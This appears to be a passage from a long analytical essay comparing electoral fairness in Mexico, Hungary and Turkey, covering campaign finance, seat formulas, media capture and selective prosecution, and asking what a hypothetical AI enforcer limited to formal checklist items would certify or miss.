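Two-thirds of Mexicans got their news mainly from television, and according to Reding, both national private networks barely concealed their preference for the PRI. The government's anti-poverty programme used a logo modelled on the party's. The programme gave grants to whole communities, whose votes were easy to look up, and people heard informally that future money would depend on how their community voted. Casar concludes that officials counted the votes properly but that "the conditions of the competition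 were not fair".

Zedillo largely agreed. Days after the vote, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that he had acknowledged how inseparable the PRI was from government institutions and had vowed to change this. On taking office he said that democratic progress was not yet sufficient and, as *Promessas Pendentes* relates, promised a definitive reform covering party finance and media access. Mirón Lince adds that soon afterwards, on a tour of Europe, Zedillo admitted that the 1994 contest had been inequitable. He did not concede that this inequity meant he had not really won.

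### The 1996 reform

The reform changed how elections were overseen and funded. It removed the interior minister from the election institute's council and made the electoral tribunal part of the judiciary. The International Republican Institute's *Mexico's 2000 Presidential, Legislative, Gubernatorial and Local Elections* (2000) credits the reform with much of the progress both bodies made towards autonomy.

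Public money became the parties' main income. The law divided 30% of it equally among the parties in Congress and 70% in proportion to their votes in the previous election. If three parties had won 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote, they would have received 45%, 31% and 24% of the money, so the largest party's share would have been smaller than its share of the vote.

Private money could make up no more than 10% of the total. Previously, one company could give a party a sum equal to 5% of all public funding for parties. The new ceiling for any donor was 0.05% of the public money for ordinary activities, about 516,000 pesos in 1997. The law banned anonymous gifts and required the institute to set spending limits by a fixed method. The ACE Project, an online reference on running elections, describes a rule under which the institute bought up to 10,000 radio spots and 400 television spots a month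 for the parties.

| Party | Declared income, 1994 | Public funding, 1997 | Campaign spending, 1997 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRI | 73.3% | 42.1% | 36.6% |
| PAN | 14.4% | 25.0% | about 25% |
| PRD | 3.4% | 18.5% | about 24% |

The first two columns come from Mirón Lince and the last from de Swaan. The spending limit helped narrow the gap, because the PRI spent almost everything it was allowed to. In 2000 its share of campaign spending was 38%, according to Greene.

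The opposition used much of its new money to buy publicity. The share of the PRD's budget spent on press, radio and television rose from 2.3% in 1994 to 40% in 1997. De Swaan's percentages imply that in 1997 the PRI spent about 220 million pesos on the media, the PAN 170 million and the PRD 95 million. These figures cover only paid publicity, not how the networks treated the parties in their news programmes.

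A November 1996 Los Angeles Times editorial, *Mexico's Political Life*, complained that the PRI had abandoned the reform terms the parties had negotiated over 18 months. The final version restricted coalitions and media access, and gave the PRI the largest share of public funds. The PRI still lost its majority in the Chamber of Deputies in 1997, when no party won more than 40% of the vote, and also lost the government of Mexico City. In July 2000 the PAN's Vicente Fox won the presidency.

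### Reform, crisis or privatization

Greene argues that privatization mattered most. As the state sold its companies, the PRI had fewer jobs and less money to distribute, moderates began joining the opposition, and it became electable. In *The Political Economy of Authoritarian Single-Party Dominance* (2010), Greene finds a similar pattern across countries, where dominant parties survived poor economic performance but failed after privatization.

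The timing suggests that the reform mattered as well. By 1994 the state sector had been shrinking for a decade, yet the PRI still accounted for over 70% of campaign spending. The party's share then halved in three years, just as the new funding law came into force. Privatization may be why the PRI accepted the law. Greene describes the party looking for new income, first from business and then from the public budget, as its illicit sources dried up. Flores-Díaz, in *A Brief Review of the History of Reforms to the Legal Regulations*, also argues that the increase in public funding was meant to protect the PRI if it lost power.

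Others emphasise the financial crisis of 1994–95, which bankrupted many families and small businesses. *The Transformation of Mexican Politics* holds that the crisis forced Zedillo into the reform and that angry voters then ended the PRI's majority. Greene's counterexample is the debt crisis of 1982, after which the PRI kept the presidency for another 18 years. The state sector was still growing until 1984, and the opposition's new recruits were moving further from the centre. But the PRI may have survived the 1988 election only by fraud. This weakens the comparison, because the earlier crisis might have been enough to remove the party if the votes had been counted honestly.

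It is also unclear how many votes the money bought. De Swaan points out that in 1994 the PAN and PRD won just over 40% of the vote with 13.5% of the spending. The PRI lost ground in all five states where it spent most per district, but this is weak evidence that the money had little effect, since the party directed it to places where it expected trouble.

The reform almost certainly equalised spending, but its effect on the vote is hard to separate from that of the crisis because both came within three years. Most plausibly, the crisis gave voters a reason to leave the PRI, and privatization and the reform made the opposition a viable alternative.

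### Fairness as a number

Assessing "equal treatment of contestants" takes judgement, but checking that "no more than 10% of a party's money may come from private sources" takes only arithmetic and honest accounts. An AI enforcer could check this limit as easily as it checks the date of an election, and so could a newspaper or a rival party. Mexico therefore shows that part of the playing field can move from the fairness items to the formal ones.

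However, the threshold has to be well chosen. In 1994 Mexico limited campaign spending and the parties stayed within the limit, so an enforcer checking those two things would have found no violation. Parties can also learn to game a threshold, and a government with enough legislative votes can abolish it, as Hungary's later did with campaign spending limits.

Such rules depend on the bodies that apply them. In *México*, Zedillo (2025) accuses the current governing party, Morena, of abolishing autonomous agencies and capturing the judiciary to end the country's democracy. He is defending his own legacy, and the government rejects the charge. President Claudia Sheinbaum has called Mexico the most democratic country in the world, a claim that *De la democracia germinal al autoritarismo* (2026) quotes with open disbelief.

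### Scoring 1994 and 2000

| Item | 1994 | 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Elections on schedule | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Adult suffrage | Pass, disputed: names missing from the lists | Pass |
| 3. Secret ballot | Pass, disputed: many breaches in Chiapas | Pass |
| 4. More than one party on the ballot | Pass: nine parties | Pass: six presidential candidates |
| 5. Candidates admitted under published criteria | Pass | Pass |
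| 6. A lawfully constituted election commission | Pass: a minister in the chair | Pass: no minister |
| 7. Observers admitted | Pass | Pass |
| 8. Results published by polling station | Pass | Pass |
| 9. Appeal to a court | Doubtful: Congress had the last word | Pass: the tribunal had it |
| 10. The winner takes office | Pass | Pass |
| Separation of state and party | Fail | Doubtful |
| Equal treatment of contestants | Doubtful | Pass |
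| Non-discriminatory access to the media | Fail | Pass, disputed: news coverage harder to regulate than airtime |

The 1994 election meets nearly all the formal items. It also went through a real certification much like the one an AI enforcer would perform. The Cámara de Diputados, the lower house of Congress, had to verify that each stage of the process had followed the law before it declared Zedillo president. The PRI held 300 of its 500 seats. Equal treatment is doubtful. Casar considers the electoral authorities neutral in 1994 but also says that the Salinas government had made destroying the PRD a major objective.

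The doubt about the 2000 election concerns money from Pemex, the state oil company. In 2003 the election institute fined the PRI 1 billion pesos for concealing 500 million pesos that had reached its presidential campaign through the oil workers' union. An AI enforcer that ruled in July 2000 using only the declared accounts would have missed this money.

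## Hungary, 2010 to 2026: lawful rules, an unequal campaign and a defeat

Hungary moved in the opposite direction from Mexico. It was a democracy when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election with its small ally, the Christian Democratic People's Party (KDNP). Over the next sixteen years the two parties made elections steadily less equal, mostly through laws that parliament passed by the correct procedure. In April 2026 they lost by a wide margin to Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider whom few Hungarians had heard of three years earlier.

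### What two-thirds of parliament can do

Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution. Fidesz and KDNP won that many seats in 2010 under an election law from 1990, which they had not designed. The old constitution required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to prepare a new one, but a two-thirds vote could remove that requirement, and Fidesz did so. In 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law. Talking Points Memo's *Hungary's Creep Toward Autocracy Helped Inspire Trump* notes that experts, the public and the opposition had little say in it.

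The new constitution left many subjects to "cardinal laws", which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote. Such a threshold normally forces a government to bargain with its opponents. Hispán (2026), in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, points out that Fidesz could reach it alone, so it used cardinal laws to entrench its own preferences. (Hispán led the observers from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national MPs.) Fidesz's two-thirds majority also chose the leaders of the Constitutional Court, the supreme court (the Curia), the prosecution service, the State Audit Office and the Media Council.

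An enforcer that examined any of these changes would have found the required number of votes, a signature and a text in the official gazette.

### From votes to seats

A new election law cut parliament from 386 members to 199. Voters elect 106 of them in single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 93 from national party lists. Most people cast two votes, one for a local candidate and one for a list.

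The two parts are linked. Votes for losing candidates go to their parties' national lists, which is a familiar way to compensate parties for votes that elected nobody. Hungary also compensates the winner, whose list gains every vote beyond the number needed to come first. Suppose three parties compete in one district:

| | Party A | Party B | Party C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes in the district | 50,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
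| Added to the national list if only losers get compensation | 0 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Added to the national list under the Hungarian rule | 19,999 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

Party A needed 30,001 votes to beat Party B, so it takes the seat and its list also gains the other 19,999.

Suppose all 106 districts vote this way and everyone backs the same party on both ballots. Party A wins every district with 55.6% of the vote. The d'Hondt formula, which Hungary uses for the lists, gives A 44 list seats, B 37 and C 12. If only losers received compensation, the split would be 36, 43 and 14. Winner compensation therefore raises A's total from 142 seats to 150. A would have a two-thirds majority either way, because most of its advantage comes from the districts.

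The official results show how large the bonus for first place has been:

| Election | Largest party | Share of list vote | Share of seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 (old law) | Fidesz–KDNP | 52.7% | 68.1% |
| 2014 | Fidesz–KDNP | 44.9% | 66.8% |
| 2018 | Fidesz–KDNP | 49.3% | 66.8% |
| 2022 | Fidesz–KDNP | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 70.9% |

The old electoral law already gave the winning party a larger share of seats than of votes. In the 2014 election, held under the new law, Fidesz kept the power to amend the constitution even though most voters had chosen other parties.

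Tisza won 141 seats in 2026, 96 in districts and 45 from the list. Fidesz won 38.6% of the list vote and got ten districts and 42 list seats, and the far-right party Mi Hazánk took the remaining six list seats. The two big parties won almost the same number of list seats because the votes for Fidesz's 96 losing candidates went to the Fidesz list. Tisza's two-thirds majority came from winning 91% of the districts. If Hungary had shared out all 199 seats in proportion to the list votes of these three parties, Tisza would have had about 109, a majority but 24 short of the number needed to amend the constitution.

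### District boundaries

Fidesz wrote the district boundaries into a cardinal law and redrew more than a third of them in 2024. Some change was due because people had moved. Budapest went from 18 seats to 16, and the surrounding county of Pest from 12 to 14. But parliament acted quickly, without an independent boundary commission, and the Venice Commission reported concerns about gerrymandering (drawing boundaries for partisan gain).

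Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, writes that some rural electoral districts had as few as 30,000 voters while city districts had up to 90,000. The gap cannot have been that wide in 2026, because the largest deviation from the average in the election observers' figures was 22%, which implies a range of roughly 56,000 to 88,000 registered voters per district.

Even so, four districts deviated by more than 20%, the limit in Hungarian law. An enforcer could detect that breach with simple division, but none of the ten formal items covers it. The Copenhagen document commits states to "universal and equal suffrage", but item 2 covers only the universal part.

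### Friendly owners and public advertising

Hungary's media capture happened largely in public, whereas Peru's government bought television coverage with secret bribes. In 2018 businesspeople close to the Hungarian government donated their newspapers, websites and stations to the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA, from its Hungarian initials), which brought together several hundred outlets. The government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority.

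State advertising kept pro-government outlets profitable. Hispán reports that the government was the country's largest single advertiser and spent disproportionately on media that supported it. Independent newspapers could print what they liked, but they had to compete with rivals that had a steady income from the state.

Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, estimates that Orbán's loyalists took over 80% of media outlets. That figure counts outlets, not audiences, and the large private channel RTL stayed independent. Events after the election are perhaps better evidence of how much the loyalty depended on Orbán holding power. The most popular channel, TV2, fired its news director and stopped broadcasting news, and one of Orbán's business allies offered to give the new government his media holdings for free.

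### The 2026 campaign

The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), the OSCE's election-observing office, watched the election with MPs from the OSCE and the Council of Europe. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) came out the day after the vote, with a longer final report promised to follow some months later. It is unclear whether that report has appeared, so the findings given here are provisional.

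Observers rated voting positively in 99% of the 1,431 polling stations they visited, and approved all but three of the 122 counts they watched. At 12% of the stations, however, some voters marked their ballots where others could see, and at 9% several people used a booth together. Turnout reached a record 79.6%. Yet the observers also concluded in their statement that "there was no level playing field", and nearly all of their reasons concern the weeks and years before polling day.

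Hungarian law does not explicitly ban the use of public office or state resources in a campaign. Orbán sent voters letters on official letterhead about war and security, the main themes of the Fidesz campaign. The state energy company put up billboards about energy security. The government ran a "national petition" on Ukraine that echoed the party's language, and sent similar messages to people who had given their contact details when they signed up for public programmes. Hispán adds that a 2018 amendment had removed government communication from the campaign rules altogether. There was very little legal basis for complaints about any of these practices.

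In June 2025, less than a year before the election, parliament abolished the limit on campaign spending. There was no cap on donations either, and parties did not have to report their finances until after the vote. Party groups in parliament received 6.8 billion forints (about €18 million) in public funding in 2024, which they could use for campaigning. Fidesz got 4.63 billion of it. Tisza had no group and got none, although it did qualify for the separate campaign subsidy. Unlike Mexico after its reform, Hungary had no spending limits for an enforcer to check against the parties' accounts.

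**The election commission.** The National Election Commission, which ruled on complaints from the parties, had 15 voting members. Parliament had elected seven of them by a two-thirds vote in 2022 for nine-year terms, and the parties with groups in parliament had appointed the other eight. The seven were law graduates without party membership, as the law requires, and one opposition party, Jobbik, had voted for them. In the sessions ODIHR attended, however, they regularly voted with the Fidesz and KDNP appointees, which made nine votes out of 15. Tisza, the government's main challenger, had a representative who could speak but not vote, because a 2022 amendment had taken the vote away from parties without a group in parliament.

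Before election day, the commission handled 236 complaints and appeals. It refused to consider half of them on formal grounds, such as a missing personal ID number or too little legal argument, and complainants could not correct even simple mistakes. In 48 decisions on the misuse of public office or resources, it dismissed the vast majority of the cases against the ruling party and upheld the few against the opposition. It usually based the dismissals on an article of the election law under which state bodies are not campaigning when they carry out their legal functions.

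Complainants could appeal to the Curia, which overturned 13 of the commission's decisions and upheld 18. Some Curia judges found that public television had favoured Fidesz. The Constitutional Court then annulled those rulings for insufficient reasoning. The same judges reached the same result with new reasons, and the Constitutional Court annulled the new rulings too. It considered the merits of five Curia decisions before the election and overturned all five in favour of the ruling party. The highest fine for biased public broadcasting was initially just under 2 million forints, or about €5,000, and the Curia cut it to a sixth of that amount.

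**Television news.** ODIHR measured how much of their news coverage the main channels gave to each side from 9 March:

| Channel | Government | Fidesz | Tisza |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 (public) | 43% | 22% | 29% |
| TV2 (private) | 51% | 21% | 26% |
| Hír TV (KESMA) | 20% | 60% | 18% |

M1's bias against Tisza appears when an enforcer adds the government's airtime to that of Fidesz and assesses the tone of coverage. If it compared only the two parties' airtime, it would conclude that M1 had favoured Tisza. M1 covered the government and Fidesz neutrally or positively, and Tisza mostly negatively. Airtime about a party also does not necessarily give it a chance to speak. Scheppele notes that public television did not invite Magyar for an interview until after the election. The private channels RTL and ATV were broadly balanced, so viewers who looked for other news could find it.

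### How Tisza won, and what that proves

Fidesz went into this election amid high prices, a stagnant economy and the memory of a 2024 scandal over a presidential pardon. Several opposition parties stood aside for Tisza, leaving only five national lists, the fewest since 1990. Magyar spent most of two years in the countryside, where Fidesz had been strongest, and sometimes spoke in six or eight villages in a day. He used social media to reach people who saw only hostile coverage on television. Orbán conceded within hours of the polls closing.

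Like the earlier defeats that Levitsky and Way list, this one confirms that the regime was competitive but does not prove that the contest was fair. Végh (2026) concludes in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* that such regimes are more vulnerable than they look when the opposition coordinates and the government has lost its legitimacy. According to Hispán's report, voters overcame an uneven playing field, but that "does not make that playing field acceptable". Tisza led by almost 15 points despite the government's advantages, and nobody knows how big its lead would have been without them. Nor does anybody know whether Fidesz would have won without them in 2022, when it led by almost 20 points.

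Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, calls the 2022 and 2026 results mirror images because the winner's shares of the vote and of the seats were almost the same both times, with the parties reversed. The seat formula distorted the result in favour of whichever party came first. The district map did not visibly hold Tisza back, although a landslide is a poor test because boundaries matter most in a close race. By contrast, state letterhead, government advertising and a loyal public broadcaster could help only the party in office.

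### Appointees who outlast the election

Magyar became prime minister on 9 May 2026, with a term that runs to 2030. Many of the officials whom Fidesz had chosen were due to stay longer:

| Office | End of term |
| --- | --- |
| President of the Constitutional Court | 2037 |
| Head of the State Audit Office | 2034 |
| Governor of the central bank | 2031 |
| Seven elected members of the election commission | 2031 |
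| President of the Curia | 2030 |
| Head of the media regulator | 2030 |
| Chair of the Fiscal Council | 2029 |

Parliament needs the consent of the Fiscal Council to pass a budget. The council's members are its chair, the central bank governor and the head of the audit office. If parliament has no budget by 31 March, the president of Hungary can dissolve it and call new elections. Scheppele points out that two votes on the council and a cooperative president would therefore have been enough to end Magyar's government within a year.

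The Fidesz majority had elected the president, Tamás Sulyok, in 2024. Magyar told him to resign by the end of May. Sulyok refused and asked the Venice Commission for an opinion. Tisza then used its two-thirds majority to change the constitution, as Fidesz had done in 2010.

The first amendment, in June, limited prime ministers to eight years in office. It counts years already served, so in practice it bars Orbán from returning to the post, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) explains. The next amendment, the seventeenth to the Fundamental Law, ended Sulyok's term, limited members of parliament to 12 years, and set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which the court's president, Péter Polt, had already reached. Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, and New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026)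 reports that Fidesz and KDNP stayed away in protest.

Sulyok signed the amendment that removed him. He said he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). The Venice Commission has still not given its opinion. In *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, Sereg (2026) expects it at the commission's session on 11 and 12 December, almost half a year after Sulyok requested it.

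### Would an enforcer have protected the old appointees?

An AI enforcer that applied the Hungarian constitution as it stood would have allowed the removal of Sulyok and Polt. Tisza had the votes for its amendment. In 2013 Fidesz had itself barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments, and an enforcer under the same restriction could only have checked the procedure. It would have approved the Fidesz constitution in 2011 for the same reason.

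The answer would have been different if Tisza had won the same votes but received a proportional share of the seats, without the bonus that Fidesz had designed for itself. With about 109 members, Tisza could have formed a government but could not have amended the constitution or any cardinal law. The enforcer would have protected every official in the table until the end of their term, and ruled against the government if it tried to bypass them. Poland has been in roughly this position since 2023. Its new government cannot overcome a president and a constitutional tribunal loyal to its predecessor, and Scheppele judges that it has made only modest progress.

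A third kind of enforcer might apply guarantees that no majority can change, such as a rule against removing judges before their terms end. Whom that rule protects depends on when enforcement starts. In 2011 it would have protected independent judges when Fidesz lowered the retirement age to 62 to force them out, a change the EU's Court of Justice later found unlawful. If the enforcer had started in 2025, it would have protected their replacements.

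Scheppele makes the strongest case for the new government's methods. She writes that Polt, chief prosecutor from 2010 to 2025, never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle, and that the "independent" officials who suddenly insisted on checks and balances had never checked Fidesz. She argues that Magyar had to choose between "a cramped conception of the rule of law" and breaking the inherited system to build a better one. She also considers delay risky, citing research which found that 90% of the democracies that recovered from autocratic capture in the last thirty years suffered another autocratic episode within five years. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, also gives a favourable early verdict and credits the government with serious democratic intentions.

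The objections are mostly about how it was done. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) agrees that the government has a mandate to undo the stacking of institutions, but criticises it for allowing only five days of public comment and for ignoring the existing impeachment procedure. It also compares the retirement age to the one Fidesz imposed in 2011. The impeachment procedure was less useful than it sounds, because an impeachment would have gone before Polt's court. The five-day consultation is harder to defend, since Tisza could have passed the same text a few months later. Three days before the election, Verfassungsblog's *Beating (Authoritarian) Populism with (Democratic) Populism* (2026) had warned that a Tisza supermajority would face no meaningful democratic controls.

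Replacing Sulyok and Polt seems justified, given what they could have blocked. The term limits are more troubling because they restrict whom Hungarians may elect, just after voters had shown that they could remove Orbán without such limits. At the next election, the 12-year limit on members of parliament will exclude many experienced Fidesz politicians and hardly anyone from Tisza, which first entered parliament in 2026. The limit would still pass item 5 on the formal checklist, since it is a published criterion that applies to everybody.

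### Scoring 2022 and 2026

| Item | 2022 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Elections on schedule | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Adult suffrage | Pass, disputed: exclusions for mental disability | Pass, disputed: the same exclusions |
| 3. Secret ballot | Pass | Pass, disputed: lapses at 12% of stations observed |
| 4. More than one party on the ballot | Pass: a joint opposition list | Pass: five national lists |
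| 5. Candidates admitted under published criteria | Pass | Pass: 655 district candidates |
| 6. A lawfully constituted election commission | Pass | Pass: a reliable pro-Fidesz majority |
| 7. Observers admitted | Pass: foreign observers | Pass: foreign observers |
| 8. Results published by polling station | Pass | Pass: from 8 p.m. on election night |
| 9. Appeal to a court | Pass | Pass: two levels of court |
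| 10. The winner takes office | Pass: Orbán stayed | Pass: Magyar took over |
| Separation of state and party | Fail | Fail |
| Equal treatment of contestants | Doubtful | Fail |
| Non-discriminatory access to the media | Fail | Fail |

Both elections pass all ten formal items, so an enforcer that checked only those items would have certified them. The pass on item 7 is the most generous, because the Copenhagen document refers to domestic as well as foreign observers, and Hungarian law gives independent domestic groups no right to watch the voting or the count.

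The fairness scores for 2022 rely partly on ODIHR's earlier recommendations on state resources, public media and legal remedies. Four years later, Hungary had still not acted on most of them. Hungary fails on equal treatment in 2026 because the election commission's decisions were one-sided. Prosecutors also tried to charge Magyar, then a member of the European Parliament, with a minor crime for throwing someone's phone into the Danube after an argument, but the Parliament refused to lift his immunity. It is unclear whether this was selective prosecution.

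## Turkey: prosecutions that are lawful one at a time

Selective prosecution was a side issue in Hungary, but in Turkey it may decide who can run for president. Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's strongest rival, has been in prison since March 2025. Every charge against him rests on a published law, and judges have reviewed his detention every month. An AI enforcer that read the files one by one could find each case lawful and miss that together they could keep him from running.

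### From a cancelled election to a cancelled degree

Erdoğan has led Turkey since 2003, first as prime minister. His Justice and Development Party (AKP) and its predecessors had run Istanbul for 25 years when İmamoğlu, of the Republican People's Party (CHP), won the mayoralty by about 13,000 votes in March 2019. The Supreme Election Council, a body of senior judges that runs Turkish elections, annulled the result. İmamoğlu won the rerun by about 800,000 votes.

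Later that year İmamoğlu called the people who had annulled the first vote "fools". In December 2022 a court sentenced him to more than two and a half years in prison for insulting public officials, and banned him from politics. The ban could take effect only after appeals, so he stayed in office. But the opposition was about to choose its candidate for the 2023 presidential election, and he had become a risky choice because the courts might disqualify him during the campaign. It chose the CHP's leader, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, who lost.

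On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University annulled İmamoğlu's 1995 degree in business management, according to Euronews' *Turkish court blocks jailed Istanbul mayor from 2028 presidential race* (2026). The university cited irregularities in his 1990 transfer from a university in Northern Cyprus. The constitution requires presidential candidates to have completed higher education. Police detained İmamoğlu on corruption charges the next day, shortly before the CHP formally made him its presidential candidate.

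Prosecutors published their indictment that November. They accuse him of bribery, rigging public tenders and running a criminal organisation, and seek a sentence of 828 to 2,352 years. He denies everything and calls the case political. The trial opened on 9 March 2026, but Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu begins 4-day defense in corruption trial* reports that he could not present his defence at that point because he and the judges disagreed about how long he could speak. He presented it in October. The court has since turned to 60 witnesses and complainants, some testifying in secret under code names, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Court to hear witnesses as 3rd hearing opens in Istanbul Municipality case*. On 4 December it released one defendant, kept 37 in custody and adjourned until 4 January 2027. By then the case had 436 defendants, according to Yeni Akit's *‘İmamoğlu suç örgütü’ davası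 4 Ocak’a ertelendi* (2026).

This is only the largest of the cases. On one day in July, İmamoğlu stood trial in three of them, according to *İmamoğlu faces 3 hearings on same day* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). His co-defendants in the espionage trial include his campaign director and a journalist, according to *İmamoğlu stands trial in espionage e case* (Hürriyet Daily News). In November an Ankara court convicted him and eight others over alleged irregularities at the CHP's 2023 congress, where Özgür Özel won the party leadership. *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that all nine received the same prison term.

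| Allegation | Latest known stage | Penalty imposed or requested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insulting election officials | Conviction in December 2022 | Over two and a half years and a political ban |
| Corruption at the Istanbul municipality | Trial resumes on 4 January 2027 | 828 to 2,352 years |
| Political espionage | Third hearing on 29 September 2026 | 15 to 20 years and a political ban |
| Forgery connected with his first degree | Next hearing on 25 December 2026 | Prison |
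| Irregularities at the CHP congress | Conviction on 18 November 2026 | Two years and one month, and a political ban |

The ban in the congress case will apply only if the conviction becomes final, as News Made Clear's *Turkey’s İmamoğlu sentenced to prison over opposition party vote* (2026) reports. The annulment of İmamoğlu's degree is already final, since the Council of State, Turkey's highest administrative court, unanimously upheld it on 25 November.

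İmamoğlu has meanwhile earned another degree, from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where he enrolled from prison. The university gave him credit for most of the course because of his earlier studies, and he wrote the remaining assignments by hand. Özel carried the papers in and out on his visits. The university confirmed that İmamoğlu graduated in July 2026, and Ankara prosecutors promptly opened a forgery investigation. Medyascope's *Jailed Istanbul Mayor earns second degree while behind bars* (2026) says that the new degree could make him eligible again, though other obstacles remain. He is now the candidate of the New Party, which Özel leads, after what Medyascope calls a forcible change of leadership at the CHP in May.

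The number of cases against İmamoğlu matters as much as their strength. To run, he has to win the case over his degree and avoid a final ban in every other case, so a single loss would keep him off the ballot. Even if an enforcer correctly overturned one bad ruling, he would probably still be unable to run.

### Trustees and the arrest of Demirtaş

The government first used these methods against Kurdish politicians. In September 2016, during the state of emergency after a failed coup, it decreed that the authorities would appoint a replacement, known as a trustee, for any mayor who lost office over a terrorism charge. In other cases the elected municipal council chooses the successor. Within about two years, trustees were running more than 90 of the 102 municipalities that the main Kurdish party had won in 2014. After the next local elections, in 2019, the government replaced most of the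 Kurdish movement's 65 mayors in the same way.

The choice of charge can therefore determine who governs a city. A court jailed İmamoğlu on corruption charges, so Istanbul's council, where the CHP had a majority, elected another CHP politician as acting mayor. Police arrested the CHP mayor of Şişli, a district of Istanbul, in the same operation, but a court jailed him on a terrorism charge, and a trustee took over.

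Item 10 on the formal checklist, that the winner takes office, gives these voters little protection. Paragraph 7.9 of the Copenhagen document lets winners serve out their term unless it is ended as regulated by law and in line with democratic procedures. A formalist could find a legal basis for the trustee in the decree and mark the item as met.

Selahattin Demirtaş was co-chair of the pro-Kurdish Peoples' Democratic Party (HDP). In the June 2015 election the party did well enough that the AKP lost its parliamentary majority for the first time since 2002. In May 2016 parliament amended the constitution to lift the immunity of 154 of its members, including 55 of the HDP's 59. Police arrested Demirtaş that November, and he spent the 2018 presidential campaign in custody. The amendment's wording covered members of every party, although only the opposition suffered from it.

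### The government's answer

The Turkish government says that independent courts are applying ordinary law, and that winning an election does not excuse anyone from answering a corruption charge. Some evidence supports this. Courts have released about two-thirds of the 107 defendants who were in custody when the Istanbul trial began. Bianet's *High courts uphold İmamoğlu’s diploma annulment, find no rights violation in detention* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Court ruled 14 to 1 on 26 November 2026 that İmamoğlu's detention did not violate his rights. The same court had found in 2020 that Demirtaş's detention lasted too long. The challenge to the CHP congress came partly from within the CHP.

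In Demirtaş's case the government argued that prosecutors were only pursuing politicians whom immunity had previously protected. Nine prosecutors' offices had drawn up 93 reports on him, and more than half of these reached parliament before Erdoğan's party allegedly began targeting its opponents. Turkish courts had also acquitted him in three cases.

The government could be prosecuting İmamoğlu selectively even if he is guilty. Some of the charges against his administration may well be true, since a city of some 16 million people awards many contracts. The court has not yet given its verdict.

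### Thirty-two sound charges

Suppose the ruling party and the opposition each run 100 cities. In each group, 40 mayors have committed an offence that prosecutors could prove, such as steering a contract to a relative. Prosecutors charge 2 of the ruling party's 40 and 30 of the opposition's. All 32 defendants are guilty, and judges convict them after fair trials.

An enforcer could examine all 32 judgments without finding a mistake. Yet an offender from the opposition had a 75% chance of being charged, while one from the ruling party had a 5% chance. The abuse is that prosecutors never charged the other 38 ruling-party offenders, and those cases produced no judgments for the enforcer to examine.

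Counting charges by party would at least raise suspicion. It would not prove anything, because the same charges could come from even-handed prosecutors:

| | Ruling party | Opposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayors charged | 2 | 30 |
| Offenders, if prosecutors are selective | 40 | 40 |
| Share of offenders charged | 5% | 75% |
| Offenders, if prosecutors are even-handed | 4 | 60 |
| Share of offenders charged | 50% | 50% |

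The number of charges is public and the same in both versions. The versions differ in the number of offenders, and the state holds nearly all the information about that: audit findings, tax inspections, complaints to the police, and prosecutors' decisions to drop a case. A government that chooses whom to charge can also choose whom to inspect, in which case offences by people it does not inspect are missing even from the confidential files.

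Partial data would still help. If prosecutors were even-handed, opposition mayors would have to offend fifteen times as often as ruling-party mayors. There are only 100 opposition mayors, so the ruling party could have no more than six offenders. If an enforcer found solid evidence from journalists or an outside auditor against 20 ruling-party mayors, it could reject the claim that prosecutors were even-handed without knowing the true number of offenders. It would need to check that the offences were similarly serious, because prosecutors everywhere put serious cases first.

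### Arrests of Russian mayors

*Staying Out of Trouble* (Buckley, Reuter and colleagues, 2022) made this kind of comparison with real data on all arrests of municipal leaders in Russia's 221 largest cities between 2002 and 2018. The dataset recorded the careers, election results and party ties of about a thousand mayors, and the charge and outcome in any criminal case against them. In a presentation of the project, Buckley and colleagues explained that it is often hard to establish whether the real reason for an individual arrest was corruption, politics or a business feud. They therefore asked which mayors were more likely to be arrested, whatever the reason.

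Opposition mayors were four times as likely to be arrested as others. The raw figures in University of Bremen's *New Publication in Comparative Political Studies* show that 10% of all the mayors were arrested, compared with 32% of those from the opposition. Mayors who had won by large margins were less likely to be arrested, whichever side they were on. The study attributes this to popular officials being useful to the regime and to the protests that arresting them can set off. Mayors who delivered votes for the government were no safer from arrest.

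These rates are shares of all mayors, because nobody knows how many had committed an offence. The study is still good evidence that belonging to the opposition raised a mayor's risk of arrest. Opposition mayors could have been more corrupt, but even if all of them were offenders, that would explain the whole gap only if no more than a quarter of the other mayors were, which is hard to believe of Russian local government. The study cannot show which of the arrested mayors would have been left alone in another party.

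An enforcer ruling on an election can use a finding about a group, because it has to decide whether the opposition as a whole could compete, but a defendant needs a ruling on their own case. The Russian pattern also may not apply to İmamoğlu, whose popularity did not protect him. A mayor who could win the presidency threatens a government much more than one who is popular only in his own city.

### The European Court's test for hidden purposes

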